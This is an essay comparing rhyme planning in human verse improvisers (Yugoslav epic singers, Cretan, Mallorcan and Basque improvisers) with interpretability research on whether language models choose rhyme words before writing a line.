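# Choosing the Rhyme First: Human Verse Composition and Language Models Compared

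## What rhyme demands of a writer, and how planning is detected in a model

End rhyme is a similarity of sound between the words that end two or more lines of verse. Many people who write or improvise rhymed verse choose the last word of a line before the rest of it. In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported something comparable in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model, which is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that the model often represents candidate rhyme words internally before it writes any of the line that will end with one of them. Other groups have since looked for the same thing in models with publicly downloadable weights, with mixed results.

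Human writers and language models could each compose a rhyming line in two orders. A writer with a *constraint-first strategy* starts with the element under the tightest constraint, here the rhyme word, and then composes the rest to fit it. A writer using *late selection* composes from left to right and picks a rhyme word only on reaching its place. Readers can rarely tell from a finished couplet which strategy produced it, so the evidence has to come from the process of writing.

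### Why the last word is the hard one

Two English words rhyme strictly when their sounds match from the last stressed vowel onwards. The rhyme is masculine if that vowel is in the final syllable, as in *night* and *light*, and feminine if it is in the syllable before, as in *needing* and *pleading*. Poets also accept slant rhymes such as *baby* and *crazy*, where the vowels match but the consonant between them differs. A *rhyme family* is a set of words that all rhyme with one another, such as *light*, *night* and *bright*.

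The standard test in research on planning in models is the rhyming couplet, a pair of lines whose last words rhyme. For example, in *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) give the model a first line that ends in *fright* and let it write a second, which might end in *night*.

The last word of the second line must rhyme with the last word of the first and also complete the sentence sensibly. A writer can usually swap in a synonym elsewhere in the line, but most synonyms for the last word won't rhyme. For example, *happy* may fit the meaning as well as *glad*, but only *glad* rhymes with *sad*.

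Some invented numbers give an idea of the difficulty. Suppose a writer has a vocabulary of 5,000 words, of which 20 rhyme with the first line. The writer composes the second line with no thought of rhyme until only the last word is missing, and at that point 50 different words would finish the sentence. Each of the 50 has a chance of 20/5,000, or 0.004, of rhyming. The chance that at least one of them does is

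1 − (1 − 0.004)^50 ≈ 0.18

or about 18%. Roughly four times in five, then, the writer is stuck and has to go back. If every fresh attempt carries the same odds, it takes between five and six attempts on average to reach a line that can rhyme at all.

The 18% figure only illustrates the difficulty, because the calculation assumes that the 50 endings are independent random draws from the vocabulary. In practice, words that can finish the same sentence tend to share a part of speech and a topic. A sentence that needs an abstract noun will allow many words in *-ation* and perhaps none in *-ight*, so the true chance could be far above 18% for one rhyme family and close to zero for another.

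If the writer instead chooses one of the 20 rhyming words first, the rhyme is certain, but the writer still has to find a sensible line that leads up to it. That is usually easier, because the subject, verb and construction are still open. Even if each word had only a one-in-five chance of yielding a good line, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.8^20, or about 99%, again assuming independence. The drawback, common in bad verse, is that a line can plainly exist for the sake of its last word.

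### A program that fixes the rhyme first

Programmers built software that chose its rhymes first well before anyone looked for this behaviour inside a language model. *Generating Topical Poetry* (Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues, 2016) describes Hafez, a program that writes fourteen-line sonnets on any topic a user types in. It first lists 1,000 words and phrases related to the topic and sorts them by rhyme. It then draws seven rhyming pairs at random, favouring pairs close in meaning to the topic, and assigns them to the ends of the lines. Suitable rhymes can be scarce. For the topic *Viking*, only 32 of the 1,000 related words appeared in the program's vocabulary of 14,368, so the designers added common words from each rhyme class and stock pairs such as *do* and *you*.

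The program writes the lines only after it has chosen the rhyme words. It uses a large network of states, each of which records a position in the poem, such as "line 2, three syllables so far". The links between states are words, and any route through the network produces fourteen lines in correct metre. To fix the rhymes, the program deletes every link into the end of a line except the one that carries the chosen word. One such network still contained 10^229 routes. The remaining routes all have correct metre and rhyme, but most are nonsense, so a neural network trained on 94,882 songs scores them for fluency.

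Ghazvininejad and colleagues' program generates a sonnet in reverse, from its last rhyme word back to its opening, because it keeps only the 50 best partial poems at each step. If it worked forwards, it would reach the end of a line with 50 candidates that all had to continue with the same fixed word, and probably none of them would lead into that word naturally. In reverse, it can choose almost any word in the vocabulary to go before the rhyme word. The awkward join moves to the beginnings of lines, where the search again has only 50 candidates.

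In another version, a network received all the rhyme words before it generated anything. The researchers showed 25 judges pairs of sonnets with identical rhyme words. The judges preferred this version 57% of the time and the original 21% of the time, and could not decide on the rest. The two versions also differed in how they were built, so receiving the rhymes in advance may not fully explain the preference.

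### Three questions for every case

Anyone can read the code of Hafez and see that it is constraint-first. Singers, rappers, poets and neural networks require evidence, and three questions organise it:

1. Does the writer choose the rhyme word before producing the line?
2. Does the writer hold on to that word while producing the line?
3. Do the earlier words of the line change to suit it?

The answer to all three questions is yes for Hafez and no for pure late selection. Mixed cases are also possible. A rapper might think of a word, forget it halfway through the line and use another, or keep it in mind throughout without preparing for it.

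A writer can know what sound a line must end on without having chosen the word. Anyone who has just heard a line end in *night* knows that the next rhyme must sound like *-ight*, but could compose the rest of the following line before picking *light*. A *planned word* is a particular word that a mind or a model represents as the end of a line not yet written. This distinction matters when comparing studies, because Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, mainly measured whether they could switch a model from one rhyme family to another, whereas Lindsey and colleagues identified individual candidate words.

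Evidence of how people plan rhymes comes mostly from their own accounts, surviving drafts and observed performances. Some singers who improvise verse, for example, say they settle the ending first. Researchers can record every internal number in a language model, change one part of the computation and have the model write the line again.

### How a language model writes a line

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. One version of the model Llama, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a tool for showing non-experts the inside of a model. For verse, the important token is the *newline*, the line break that ends a line, because it is the last token the model reads before it writes the next line.

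The model converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of *layers*, each of which adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write the step at layer ℓ as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where h is the list of numbers and h′ is the same list once attention has made its contribution. *Attention* brings in information from other tokens. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, processes each token's list separately. The list at a given token and layer is an *activation*.

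Attention lets the computation at each token draw on that token and earlier ones, but not on later ones. After the final layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next token.

This procedure has no dedicated place for a plan, but it does allow for one. The activations at the newline could contain information about a word that has not yet appeared, and every later token in the line could use that information through attention. Because the newline never receives information from later tokens, its activations stay the same however the line continues. A rhyme word represented there would therefore remain available until the line was finished.

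If a model instead selected the rhyme word late, information about the required sound and the sense of the sentence would come together only at the end of the line, where they would jointly favour a word that satisfied both. Lindsey and colleagues call this "improvisation", a term better kept for verse that people compose during performance. They expected to find late selection in a couplet where Claude rhymes "grab it" with "rabbit", but found candidate words at the newline.

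Finding a word inside an activation is hard because single numbers in the list seldom mean anything by themselves. One artificial neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a second network to re-express the model's computation using many components, only a few of which are active at a time. A component that responds to one recognisable thing, such as the word "rabbit", is a *feature*. People name features by looking at the passages that activate them most. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features. They warn that their second network imitates Claude imperfectly, so they also tested their conclusions by intervening in Claude itself.

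### What probes, steering and patching can show

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information out of activations. Ma and Rui recorded a model's activations on 1,000 couplets, trained probes to predict the rhyme word the model went on to write, and tested them on 200 more couplets. If a probe succeeds on new examples, the activations probably contain the information, though a flexible enough probe can memorise its training labels. Careful researchers therefore compare the result with that of a probe trained on random labels.

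Even a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. The newline might carry the sound of *fright* only because attention copied it from the neighboring word, with no later step of the computation depending on the copy. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives a counterexample. In a model that simply outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict numbers well ahead, but nobody would call that planning.

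*Steering* tests whether a model uses the information found in its activations. Researchers add a chosen direction to the activations and observe how the output changes. To steer from *-ing* rhymes to *-ight* rhymes, Maar and colleagues averaged a model's activations at the end of 85 lines that rhyme in *-ight* and subtracted the average for 85 lines that rhyme in *-ing*. They then multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to the activations at a single token. Given a first line that ends in "a bird's wing", the model Gemma2 9B normally continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering changed both the last word and the words leading up to it.

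Such success shows that activations at that point can influence the rhyme. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally works because, as Barez and colleagues point out, an added direction may disturb several features at once or produce the desired output through an unintended mechanism.

*Activation patching* avoids some of the artificiality by inserting an activation that the model computed in another run. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". A researcher runs the second prompt again, replacing one activation with its counterpart from the first. If the model now outputs "Paris", that activation was enough to change the answer. For rhyme, the researcher inserts the newline activation from a couplet with a different rhyme and checks whether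 the second line ends with the new rhyme sound.

Probing and patching can give very different results. Ma and Rui's probes could detect the rhyme at the newline in the largest model of each of three families, but patching at the newline redirected the rhyme in only one of the models they tested, Gemma-3-27B. The others relied throughout on the activation at the last word of the first line.

A failed intervention also needs careful reading, because the method may have missed a rhyme mechanism that exists. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried six methods on the small model Gemma 2 2B, including patching and ordinary steering, and none redirected the rhyme. Steering on individual features did, raising the probability of the chosen word to 52% in the best case. This worked only at the final token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme word, so it is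 not evidence that the model chose the rhyme early.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule for matching claims to evidence. Probes establish associations, while steering and patching establish an intervention's average effect over the prompts tested. Neither steering nor patching shows that the route it found is the only one, or establishes what a model would have written in a particular case under a change that nobody made.

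### Forward and backward planning

Researchers divide planning in language models into two parts. In *forward planning*, the model forms an internal representation that causes a particular word or rhyme to appear later. In *backward planning*, it uses that representation to choose the words that lead up to that word or rhyme. The first concerns whether a model settles on its rhyme early and keeps it, and the second whether the rest of the line changes to suit the rhyme. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani et al., 2025) uses a similar pair of criteria, called Future-Token Encoding and Precursor Influence.

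In Hanna and Ameisen's example of backward planning, a model has to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", and the natural answer is "an accountant". To write "an" and not "a", the model needs some representation of "accountant" just one word early, and that representation has to affect the article. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", by contrast, a model may well represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", but it would write "is" in any case, so this is forward planning without backward planning.

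In verse the earlier words are harder to judge, because many different lines can lead to the same rhyme. Maar and colleagues devised a regeneration test. They take the second line of a couplet that a model has written, remove its last word, and have the model supply the missing word without seeing the first line, so it has no indication that it should rhyme. If it still produces a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance, the rest of the line must have been leading toward that rhyme.

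Shared subject matter could produce the same result. A first line about the night invites a second about stars and lamps, which may well end in *light* even if the model did not plan it. A better comparison keeps the first line fixed and steers the model towards a new rhyme. If the words before the ending change to suit the new rhyme, the new plan has altered the rest of the line as well as its ending.

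Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger Qwen-3 models they studied, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, plan forward when they complete couplets but show little sign of planning backward. Such a model has a rhyme ready but does little to prepare the line for it, so at the end of the line it has much the same problem as the writer with 50 possible endings and 20 rhymes.

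## Epic singers and ready-made phrases

In the 1930s, men in Yugoslav villages and market towns still gathered in coffee houses to hear singers perform epics that could run to thousands of lines. Milman Parry, an American classicist, and his student Albert Lord recorded hundreds of these performances, hoping to learn how poets had composed the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey*. They concluded that each singer composed the song as he performed it, out of phrases and scenes he already knew, rather than reciting it from memory.

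Most lines of this verse do not rhyme. Some do (in one passage, two successive lines end in *dođe*, "came", and *prođe*, "passed"), but rhyme is optional. The singer must fit each line to the metre, and quickly. In *Singers*, a chapter of *The Singer of Tales*, Lord (1960) reports that singers often sang ten to twenty lines a minute, which is one line every three to six seconds.

### The line and the formula

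A line has ten syllables, and a word almost never straddles the fourth and fifth, so the singer fills a space of four syllables and then a space of six. He doesn't count the syllables. According to *The Formula* (Lord, 1960), a boy who grows up hearing the songs absorbs the length of the line together with phrases that fit it, and as an adult he might not be able to say how many syllables it has.

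Parry used the word *formula* for a phrase that singers regularly use, in the same metrical position, to express one basic idea. Common ideas have formulas of several lengths:

| Idea | First half (4 syllables) | Second half (6 syllables) | Whole line (10 syllables) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in Prilip" | U Prilipu | u Prilipu gradu | U Prilipu gradu bijelome ("in Prilip, that white city") |
| "in the tower" | A na kuli | na bijeloj kuli ("in the white tower") | Na bijeloj od kamena kuli ("in the white tower of stone") |

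The city and the tower are white largely because there is room in the line for the adjective. The singer can also replace Prilip with any city whose name has three syllables in the same grammatical case, such as *Stambolu* or *Travniku*, so he needs one pattern rather than a separate phrase for every city. Lord thought these patterns mattered more than the formulas themselves, and that someone who only collected and shuffled phrases would never become a singer.

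### Mounting a horse in ten syllables

Heroes in these songs are always getting on horses. Lord followed that one idea through about nine thousand lines by Salih Ugljanin, a former cattle trader and coffee-house keeper who gave his age as 85. Ugljanin often begins the line with *Jalah reče* ("'By Allah,' he said"), which uses up the first four syllables. The verb and the horse then have to share the other six. *Zasede* ("he mounted") has three syllables and so does *đogata* ("white horse"), which gives

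*Jalah reče, zasede đogata.*

If the horse is black, the word is *vranca*, which has only two syllables. The verb must now supply four, so Ugljanin uses a longer form of it:

*Jalah reče, zasednuo vranca.*

When the singer wants to say more about the horse, he moves the verb into the first half of the line and adds *pa* ("then") to fill its four syllables. He can then use the remaining six syllables to describe the horse, as in *Pa zasede krilata đogata*, "Then he mounted his winged white horse". When he names the riders, he puts them in the first half and the verb at the end of the line, as in *Svi konjici konje zasedoše*, "All the horsemen mounted their horses".

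Ugljanin hardly ever had two phrases for the same idea in the same space. Lord found one exception, a pair of near-identical verbs, and suspected that Ugljanin chose between them by alliteration. Having so few alternatives presumably helps a singer who has a few seconds per line, because once he has decided what to say and where in the line to say it, he has little left to choose.

### How much of a song is formula

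Lord measured how far Ugljanin relied on ready-made phrases by checking fifteen lines from the middle of a song about Baghdad against about 12,000 lines by the same singer. He counted a phrase as a formula if it filled a half-line or a whole line and occurred more than once. To keep the test strict, he ignored repetitions in Ugljanin's two other versions of the same song. By this count, a quarter of the whole lines and half of the half-lines were formulas.

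The rest of the sample was "formulaic" in a looser sense. Each remaining line or half-line matched another in rhythm and grammar and shared at least one word with it in the same position. The greeting *davur đogo* ("hail, whitey") was left out of the strict count only because Ugljanin's other songs used *davur* before two other words for a horse but never before *đogo*.

Singers use formulas to make single lines, and they mostly get from one line to the next by adding another complete statement, a habit Parry named the "adding style". Of the 2,400 lines Lord reports on, 44.5% ended a sentence. Another 40.6% made complete sense by the end of the line although the sentence went on, and only 14.9% needed the next line to make sense, so a singer working this way seldom has to carry an incomplete thought across a line ending.

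Singers also use a unit larger than the line, the *theme*, which is a stock episode such as an assembly, the writing of a letter or the arming of a hero. The singer can treat it briefly or at length. Avdo Međedović, whom Lord considered the most gifted singer he recorded, once listened to another man's song of 2,294 lines and then sang his own version in 6,313 lines.

### Disputes over the theory

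Lord hoped that his findings would apply well beyond Yugoslavia, and other scholars soon found formulas in *Beowulf*, the *Song of Roland* and the Psalms. In *Composition*, the anthropologist Ruth Finnegan (2025) accepts that singers can compose long poems from traditional patterns as they perform, but she objects to much of what people have concluded from that finding.

One of Finnegan's complaints is that scholars disagree on whether a formula is a repetition of metre, grammar or meaning, and on how long the phrase has to be. This is a serious problem for Lord's broadest claim, that nothing in the song is free of formula, because if a shared rhythm and one shared word are enough, few lines would probably fail to qualify. His stricter figures are more convincing, since they count phrases that recur, but they come from a sample of only thirty half-lines. The evidence for Homer has a similar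 weakness. Finnegan points out that the usual figure of 80 to 90% formulaic content rests mainly on the opening lines of the two poems, which may not be typical.

She also denies that a formulaic style proves oral composition. Lord still maintained in 1968 that the density of formulas could separate oral poems from written ones. But Old English writers used a heavily formulaic style even when translating from Latin, and Xhosa poets in South Africa who compose aloud also write poems in the same style. Readers therefore can't tell from a text full of formulas how the poet worked, just as they can't tell from a finished couplet.

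For the Yugoslav singers, though, we have evidence besides the texts. Parry and Lord watched them perform, and at first tried to fill gaps in their transcript of one performance by using a later performance of the same song. They had to give up because the wording had changed too much. It would not have changed so much if the singers had been reciting a memorised text.

Finnegan's examples from elsewhere show that some oral poets work differently. Somali poets may spend days on a poem in private before anyone hears it, and reciters then learn it by heart. In the Gilbert Islands in the Pacific, a poet would draft a song alone overnight, have friends criticise it the next day, and then revise it alone. Lord could exclude such cases because he defined oral poetry as poetry composed in performance. That definition protects his theory from counterexamples but limits what it covers, so whether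 Basque improvisers or rappers depend on formulas has to be established case by case.

### Formulas as ordinary language

Lord compared learning to sing epics with learning to speak. A child picks up sentence patterns by hearing and using them, not by memorising sentences from a list, and a young singer learns half-lines the same way. In *Formulaic creativity*, Pagán Cánovas and Antović develop the comparison using cognitive linguistics, which explains grammar through general mental abilities and everyday use.

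Linguists of this school describe a language as a stock of *constructions*, patterns that pair a form with a meaning and have slots for different words. For example, "They talked me out of my decision" uses the same construction as "John kicked the ball out of the room". Neither *talked* nor *decision* normally involves movement, so the sense that somebody has moved somebody else comes from the construction. Pagán Cánovas and Antović regard a formula as a construction that also has to fit a metre. They compare the theme to a *frame*, the background knowledge that lets someone who hears about lunch in a restaurant assume a table, a waiter and a bill.

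On this account, an epic singer who fills the second half of a line is doing roughly what all speakers do, within tighter limits. This makes the singer's speed less mysterious, since ordinary talk is fast too. However, Pagán Cánovas himself later pointed out that if people assemble utterances from separate units, it is hard to explain how they learn those units or create new ones. He proposed instead that speakers and singers learn direct links between features of sound and differences of meaning, without a fixed stock of units in between.

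The psychologist David Rubin, who approached oral poetry through memory, argued that several weak constraints can together do what none of them does alone. In one experiment, people produced the target word 19% of the time when given only a rhyme, 14% when given only its category, and 97% when given both. For example, many words rhyme with *moon* and several words name kinds of cutlery, but *spoon* is the only common word that does both. The encyclopedia entry *Oral Traditions* similarly describes rhyme as calling up a set of words and meaning as singling out one of them.

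Rubin used the same idea to explain how children preserve counting-out rhymes almost word for word without writing them down. Rhythm, sound and meaning together rule out nearly every alternative, so a child who follows the genre's rules arrives at the traditional wording without having learnt it by rote. Similarly, *Oral Traditions* reports that singers who perform the same ballad twice are less likely to change words that have a poetic link to other words.

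Unrhymed epic has fewer such links, but metre can play a similar part. Few phrases mean "mounted his black horse" and fill exactly six syllables, and Ugljanin seems to have had just one. But Rubin's work concerns the recall of existing words, and a singer who expands a song to nearly three times its length is doing more than recalling it.

### Where the singer looks ahead

A singer plans the story further ahead than anything else. He knows the plot before he starts and usually knows how each theme will end. In the songs that Parry and Lord collected, for example, the last hero to join an army is almost always Tale of Orašac, a popular and eccentric character. The singer may know a hundred lines in advance that Tale is coming, but he has not yet settled the wording of the line in which Tale appears.

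Within a line, it is much less clear that the singer chooses the last word first. Many lines end in a stored phrase. In *Vino pije Kraljeviću Marko* ("Kraljević Marko is drinking wine"), the hero's name and title fill the last six syllables. Finnegan gives a Greek parallel, in which "Achilles, son of Peleus" exactly fills the second part of a Homeric line. The singer probably has Marko in mind before he starts the line, but only because the sentence is about Marko. Any six-syllable phrase that named him would fit, whatever sound it ended on.

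In this metre the difficulty is spread across the half-line, not concentrated in the last word as in rhymed verse. The last syllable may even be the least important. Lord notes that singers sometimes swallow the tenth syllable completely or carry it over to the start of the next line. Singers have little reason to work out the end of a line in advance if the audience may not hear all of it.

Earlier words sometimes change to suit later ones. Ugljanin sings *zasede* when the horse is white and *zasednuo* when it is black, so the form of the verb depends on a noun he has not yet sung. This resembles backward planning, but over a distance of only one word. He also need not have worked it out while singing. If he remembered *zasednuo vranca* as a single phrase, some singer had fitted the verb to the noun long before, perhaps Ugljanin himself while practising as a boy, and he only had to recall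 it in performance. Transcripts can't show whether he chose the verb as he sang or recalled the whole phrase.

New words are a better test, because the singer has no stored phrase for them. In a song about a recent war, Ugljanin wanted to mention a telegram, *teligraf*. He had a line for the arrival of a letter, *Od sultana brže knjiga dođe* ("A letter came swiftly from the sultan"), and he replaced *knjiga* with the new word. The line came out a syllable too long, because *teligraf* has three syllables and *knjiga* has two. He apparently started on the familiar pattern without checking that the new word would fit. Later in the song he found a version that worked, *Pa kad takav teligraf dolazi* ("When such a telegram arrived"), with a different verb at the end. A missing rhyme would be harder to hide than a line of the wrong length. Lord says that audiences scarcely notice the wrong length,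 and that the singer stretches or squeezes the tune to fit.

So the recordings offer no sign that these singers choose a line's last word first and keep it in mind while composing the rest. They meet a strict constraint mainly by using phrases that already satisfy it. Some of them could evidently rhyme on the spot. John Miles Foley, an American scholar of oral epic, described a singer who improvised a rhyming quatrain in the metre of the epics. Sykäri writes in *Beginning from the End* (2017) that this surprised her, because people in Crete, where she had done fieldwork, make that kind of rhymed comment all the time. When she asked Foley about it in 2006, he confirmed that those present had never known the singer to do it before. Nobody seems to have recorded how the singer found his rhymes.

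## Sung improvisers who choose the ending first

In Crete, friends who gather to sing sometimes answer one another in improvised rhymed couplets. When Sykäri began studying these exchanges in 1997, many of the singers found it hard to explain how they composed the couplets, because long practice had made the process automatic. Those she got to know better took her through detailed examples. She later questioned two professional improvisers in Mallorca and several freestyle rappers in Finland, and compared their answers with transcripts of performances.

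Sykäri found much the same method in all three places. A competent improviser usually works out the rhyme word before the words that lead up to it, and saves the strongest point for the end. A couplet therefore typically has a light *priming line* followed by an *argument line* that carries the point. The audience hears the priming line first, but the improviser may have settled the argument line before it. Her conclusions cover short verse that argues, teases or comments, not long narrative songs such as the Yugoslav epics.

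### Three ways to begin a couplet

The improvisers described three orders of composition:

1. Work out the second line in advance, and make up the first while singing it.
2. Pick both rhyme words, then build two lines that end with them.
3. Pick only the first rhyme word, start singing, and find the second rhyme before the first line is over.

Cretan composers told Sykäri that starting with both rhyme words was the most common and effective way to improvise. Sometimes a complete line, usually the second, came to them, and they fitted the other line to it. When they had to reply very quickly, they started with a single rhyme word, and searching for the second could lead them to an argument they had not thought of when they began.

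It is hard to tell how often improvisers use each order, because Sykäri gives no counts. She writes that competent improvisers mostly settle the last rhyme word or both rhyme words first, but then calls starting from the first rhyme word alone "equally common".

All three orders are constraint-first, since the improviser always has a rhyme word before composing the line that ends with it. Nobody described late selection. The orders differ in how much the improviser knows at the start. An improviser who has already worked out the second line knows what the couplet will claim, while one who has only the first rhyme word knows little more than how the first line will end.

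Cretan custom also gives singers extra time. At a singing event, the rest of the company repeats the first line in chorus, so the singer could use the repeat to polish the second line. Nobody repeats the second line, and the next singer comes straight in.

### Voters and a boat

Georgos Sifakis, a Cretan composer and tavern owner, recited for Sykäri a rude couplet about village politics. Its argument line is

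*O,ti skatá' ne o próedros / íne ke i psifofóri*

which means that the voters are the same shit as the village president they elected. The wording is a reusable pattern. Sifakis knew another couplet that makes the same complaint about a café owner and his customers, with only the two nouns changed.

A singer who wants to end on *psifofóri* ("voters") needs a first line that ends in *-óri*. The stress must also fall on the last syllable but one, as it does at the end of every line in this metre. *Vapóri* ("boat") meets both requirements, so the singer now needs something to say about a boat. The couplet opens

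*Ta portokália tou horioú / yemízoune vapóri*

or "The oranges of the village fill up a boat". The oranges have nothing to do with the voters. They are there because something has to fill the boat, and the boat is there because it rhymes. In the café version, tomatoes (*domátes*) sprout above the dung so that the next line can end on customers (*pelátes*).

The singer has therefore chosen the rhyme word *voters* before *boat*. Because the audience hears *boat* first, *voters* seems to have been chosen to rhyme with it.

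Sykäri inferred the order of composition from the couplet's text, without having watched anyone compose it. The inference is reasonable, because a singer who began with oranges would have been unlikely to find a rhyme that insulted the electorate. But these couplets commonly open with lines about nature, and a singer who knew many such lines and the insult pattern might have put the two halves together in either order.

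Another of Sifakis's couplets is better evidence, because he improvised it himself. It was late, and he wanted people to leave his tavern. He sang that the night was beautiful, but asked who would be capable, at eight the next morning, of waking up. Sykäri thinks he most probably started from the last word, *ksipnísi* ("wake up"), and then picked *dayiandísi* ("be capable of") from the many verb forms with the same ending. Greek word order is flexible enough for a verb to go at the end of the line. The first line begins the sentence that the second completes, so it prepares for the ending in meaning as well as sound.

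### Keeping an ending in mind in Mallorca

An improviser in a Mallorcan verse duel has to remember the ending for much longer than the two lines of a couplet. Two singers take turns teasing each other, without instruments, in stanzas that usually have eight to twelve lines of seven syllables. Each stanza uses only two rhyme sounds.

Mateu Matas and Maribel Servera, who both perform and teach, explained their method to Sykäri. Each listens to the opponent and, by the time the opponent reaches the closing lines, has decided on a "principal idea" for the last two lines of the reply. The wording is still approximate, but the two rhyme words are fixed. The whole stanza uses the same two rhyme sounds, so these words determine how every line will end. The singer sings the opening line twice, develops the theme for as long as needed and finishes with the prepared lines.

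Matas estimated that he forgets his draft perhaps once in 30 turns and has to invent a new ending as he sings. More often, he discards it because he thinks of a better one while singing. These are one experienced performer's impressions, but they suggest that the singer usually keeps the draft but doesn't feel bound by it. Matas can change the planned words much more easily than their rhyme, because by then the audience has heard several lines on the same two rhymes.

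A duel from January 2015 shows how hard it is to tell from a transcript what an improviser planned in advance. Matas asked Blai Salom, a new father performing in a hat, whether he had been wearing it when he conceived the child. Salom spent the first half of his eight-line reply promising an answer, which he said he would give "like a bird" (*ocell*). Four lines later he gave the answer, and his last two lines were a bawdy joke about taking the hat off the "bird". If he had planned the joke, that would explain why a bird appeared in his second line for no obvious reason. But he might just as well have used *ocell* for the rhyme and noticed the joke later.

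Matas learned partly from Basque singers and from Alexis Díaz-Pimienta, a Cuban improviser who has written a long study of the *décima*, a ten-line stanza popular across the Spanish-speaking world. The décima rhymes *abbaaccddc*. A singer who prepares the last two lines has fixed the sounds *d* and *c*, but the audience hears neither until line six. The first five lines can therefore use any rhyme sounds, whereas in Mallorca the prepared ending governs the stanza's sound from the first line.

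### How a Basque singer builds a stanza

The fullest description of the method comes from Andoni Egaña, who had won four Basque national championships in a row when he wrote *The process of creating improvised Bertsos* (Egaña, 2007). A *bertso* is a sung stanza, and a *bertsolari* is a singer who improvises them. Someone proposes a topic, and the singer starts after a pause of perhaps 15 or 20 seconds. No rule limits the pause, but the audience grows impatient. The stanza lasts about 40 seconds.

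In one common form, lines of ten and eight syllables alternate, and the four shorter lines share one rhyme. The ten-syllable lines should divide into two groups of five. Other forms need five, seven or nine rhymes. A singer must not repeat a rhyme word with the same meaning within a stanza, and audiences and judges punish this more than any other technical fault. Choosing the last word of a bertso sets the rhyme for the whole stanza, so the singer needs to know enough other words that fit it.

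Egaña recommends thinking of the end first, and works through an example by Aitor Mendiluze, who sang at a festival in 1997. The topic was a good friend who offers you pills that will improve your performance. Mendiluze's first thought was that he would be better but would no longer be himself. He fitted this into ten syllables plus eight. Several wordings were possible, with *utzita*, *gabe* or *ordea* as the last word, and he took *ordea* ("though") partly because so many suitable words end in *-ea*. Half a second before he began, he also thought of *hobea* ("better") and reserved it for the rhyme before the last. He found the other five rhymes as he sang:

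| Rhyme word | What he tells the friend | When he chose the word |
|---|---|---|
| *noblea* ("honest") | I thought you were loyal and honest | While singing |
| *gordea* ("hidden") | You too have a dark side that you keep hidden | While singing |
| *dotorea* ("nice") | Your offer is not as nice as it looks | While singing |
| *umorea* ("mood") | It will improve my mood | While singing |
| *doblea* ("double") | It will double my skills | While singing |
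| *hobea* ("better") | With the pills I could be better than I am | Just before starting |
| *ordea* ("though") | I will be better, but I won't be me | First of all |

Mendiluze first decided what he wanted to say last, then looked for a way of saying it that would be easy to rhyme with. The word he ended on adds almost nothing to the meaning, but the earlier lines prepare for the ending. He voices his doubts about the friend and the offer, then lists what the pills would do for him, and the last line names what he would lose by taking them. Egaña was reconstructing another man's thoughts ten years after the performance, but if his account is right, Mendiluze chose a word before he started, held on to it for most of a minute and shaped the rest of the stanza to suit it. That would make the stanza as clear a case of constraint-first composition as the sonnet program Hafez.

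To find rhymes quickly, a singer needs to keep them in some order. Egaña pictures a rhyme family as a daisy, with the most frequent and adaptable words at the centre and groups such as adjectives, loanwords or words with related meanings in the petals. He lists twenty words in *-ina*, among them *egina* ("done"), *sorgina* ("witch"), *arina* ("light") and *mina* ("pain"). A singer who takes each rhyme from a different petal has to build each sentence differently, which keeps the stanza from becoming monotonous. It also reduces the risk of using the same word twice.

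Egaña thinks the method keeps singers from saying quite what they want to say, because they can say only what the metre and their available rhymes permit. He also thinks that a singer trained in these rules is more comfortable with them than without them.

His article appeared in a special issue of the journal *Oral Tradition* (2007). In an interview in the same issue, he describes seeing the end of the stanza ahead of him and having to judge how far from it to begin. If he starts too close to his conclusion, he runs out of things to say before he gets there, and if he starts too far away, the connection becomes too long.

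### When there is no ending ready

The method sometimes fails. Egaña says that every improviser has at some point run out of time and had to start singing without an idea for the end. Singers also forget the ending halfway through and have to invent another, which is rarely as good. Working out the whole stanza beforehand is the opposite mistake, because the singer is then reciting from memory and one slip can ruin the whole bertso.

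In some formats, singers cannot plan at all. In one, the person who sets the topic also sings the opening of the stanza, and the bertsolari must continue at once in the same rhyme. In another, two or more singers take turns building a single stanza, so none of them knows what will come next. The singer Joxe Agirre repeats a story in *Oral Tradition* that Basarri, another singer, once found the imposed rhymes so difficult that he sat down without singing a word.

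Duels are more complicated, because a singer can prepare an ending while the opponent is singing but may then have to abandon it. Egaña discusses a debate in which Maialen Lujanbio played a hill walker and Peñagarikano played the engineer of a planned wind farm. Near the end, the engineer told her to pick up a piece of litter if she loved nature so much. She answered that he would have picked it up himself if it had been a banknote. He replied that she would never have dropped it if it had been one.

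Peñagarikano can't have prepared that retort before he heard her last line, because his last line turns hers around and ends on the same word, *balitz* ("if it were"). He must have thought of it in the moment before he began or while singing. His first rhyme word, *murritz*, already rhymes with *balitz*, as it would if he had the retort from the start, but he could also have borrowed her rhymes first and thought of the retort later.

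### How singers learn the method

In Mallorca, according to Sykäri, beginners first learn to think in rhyme families. Egaña says in *Oral Tradition* that he largely taught himself in the early 1980s, with a rhyming dictionary by the champion Xabier Amuriza. One summer he worked with his father in the mornings and practised series of rhymes after his siesta.

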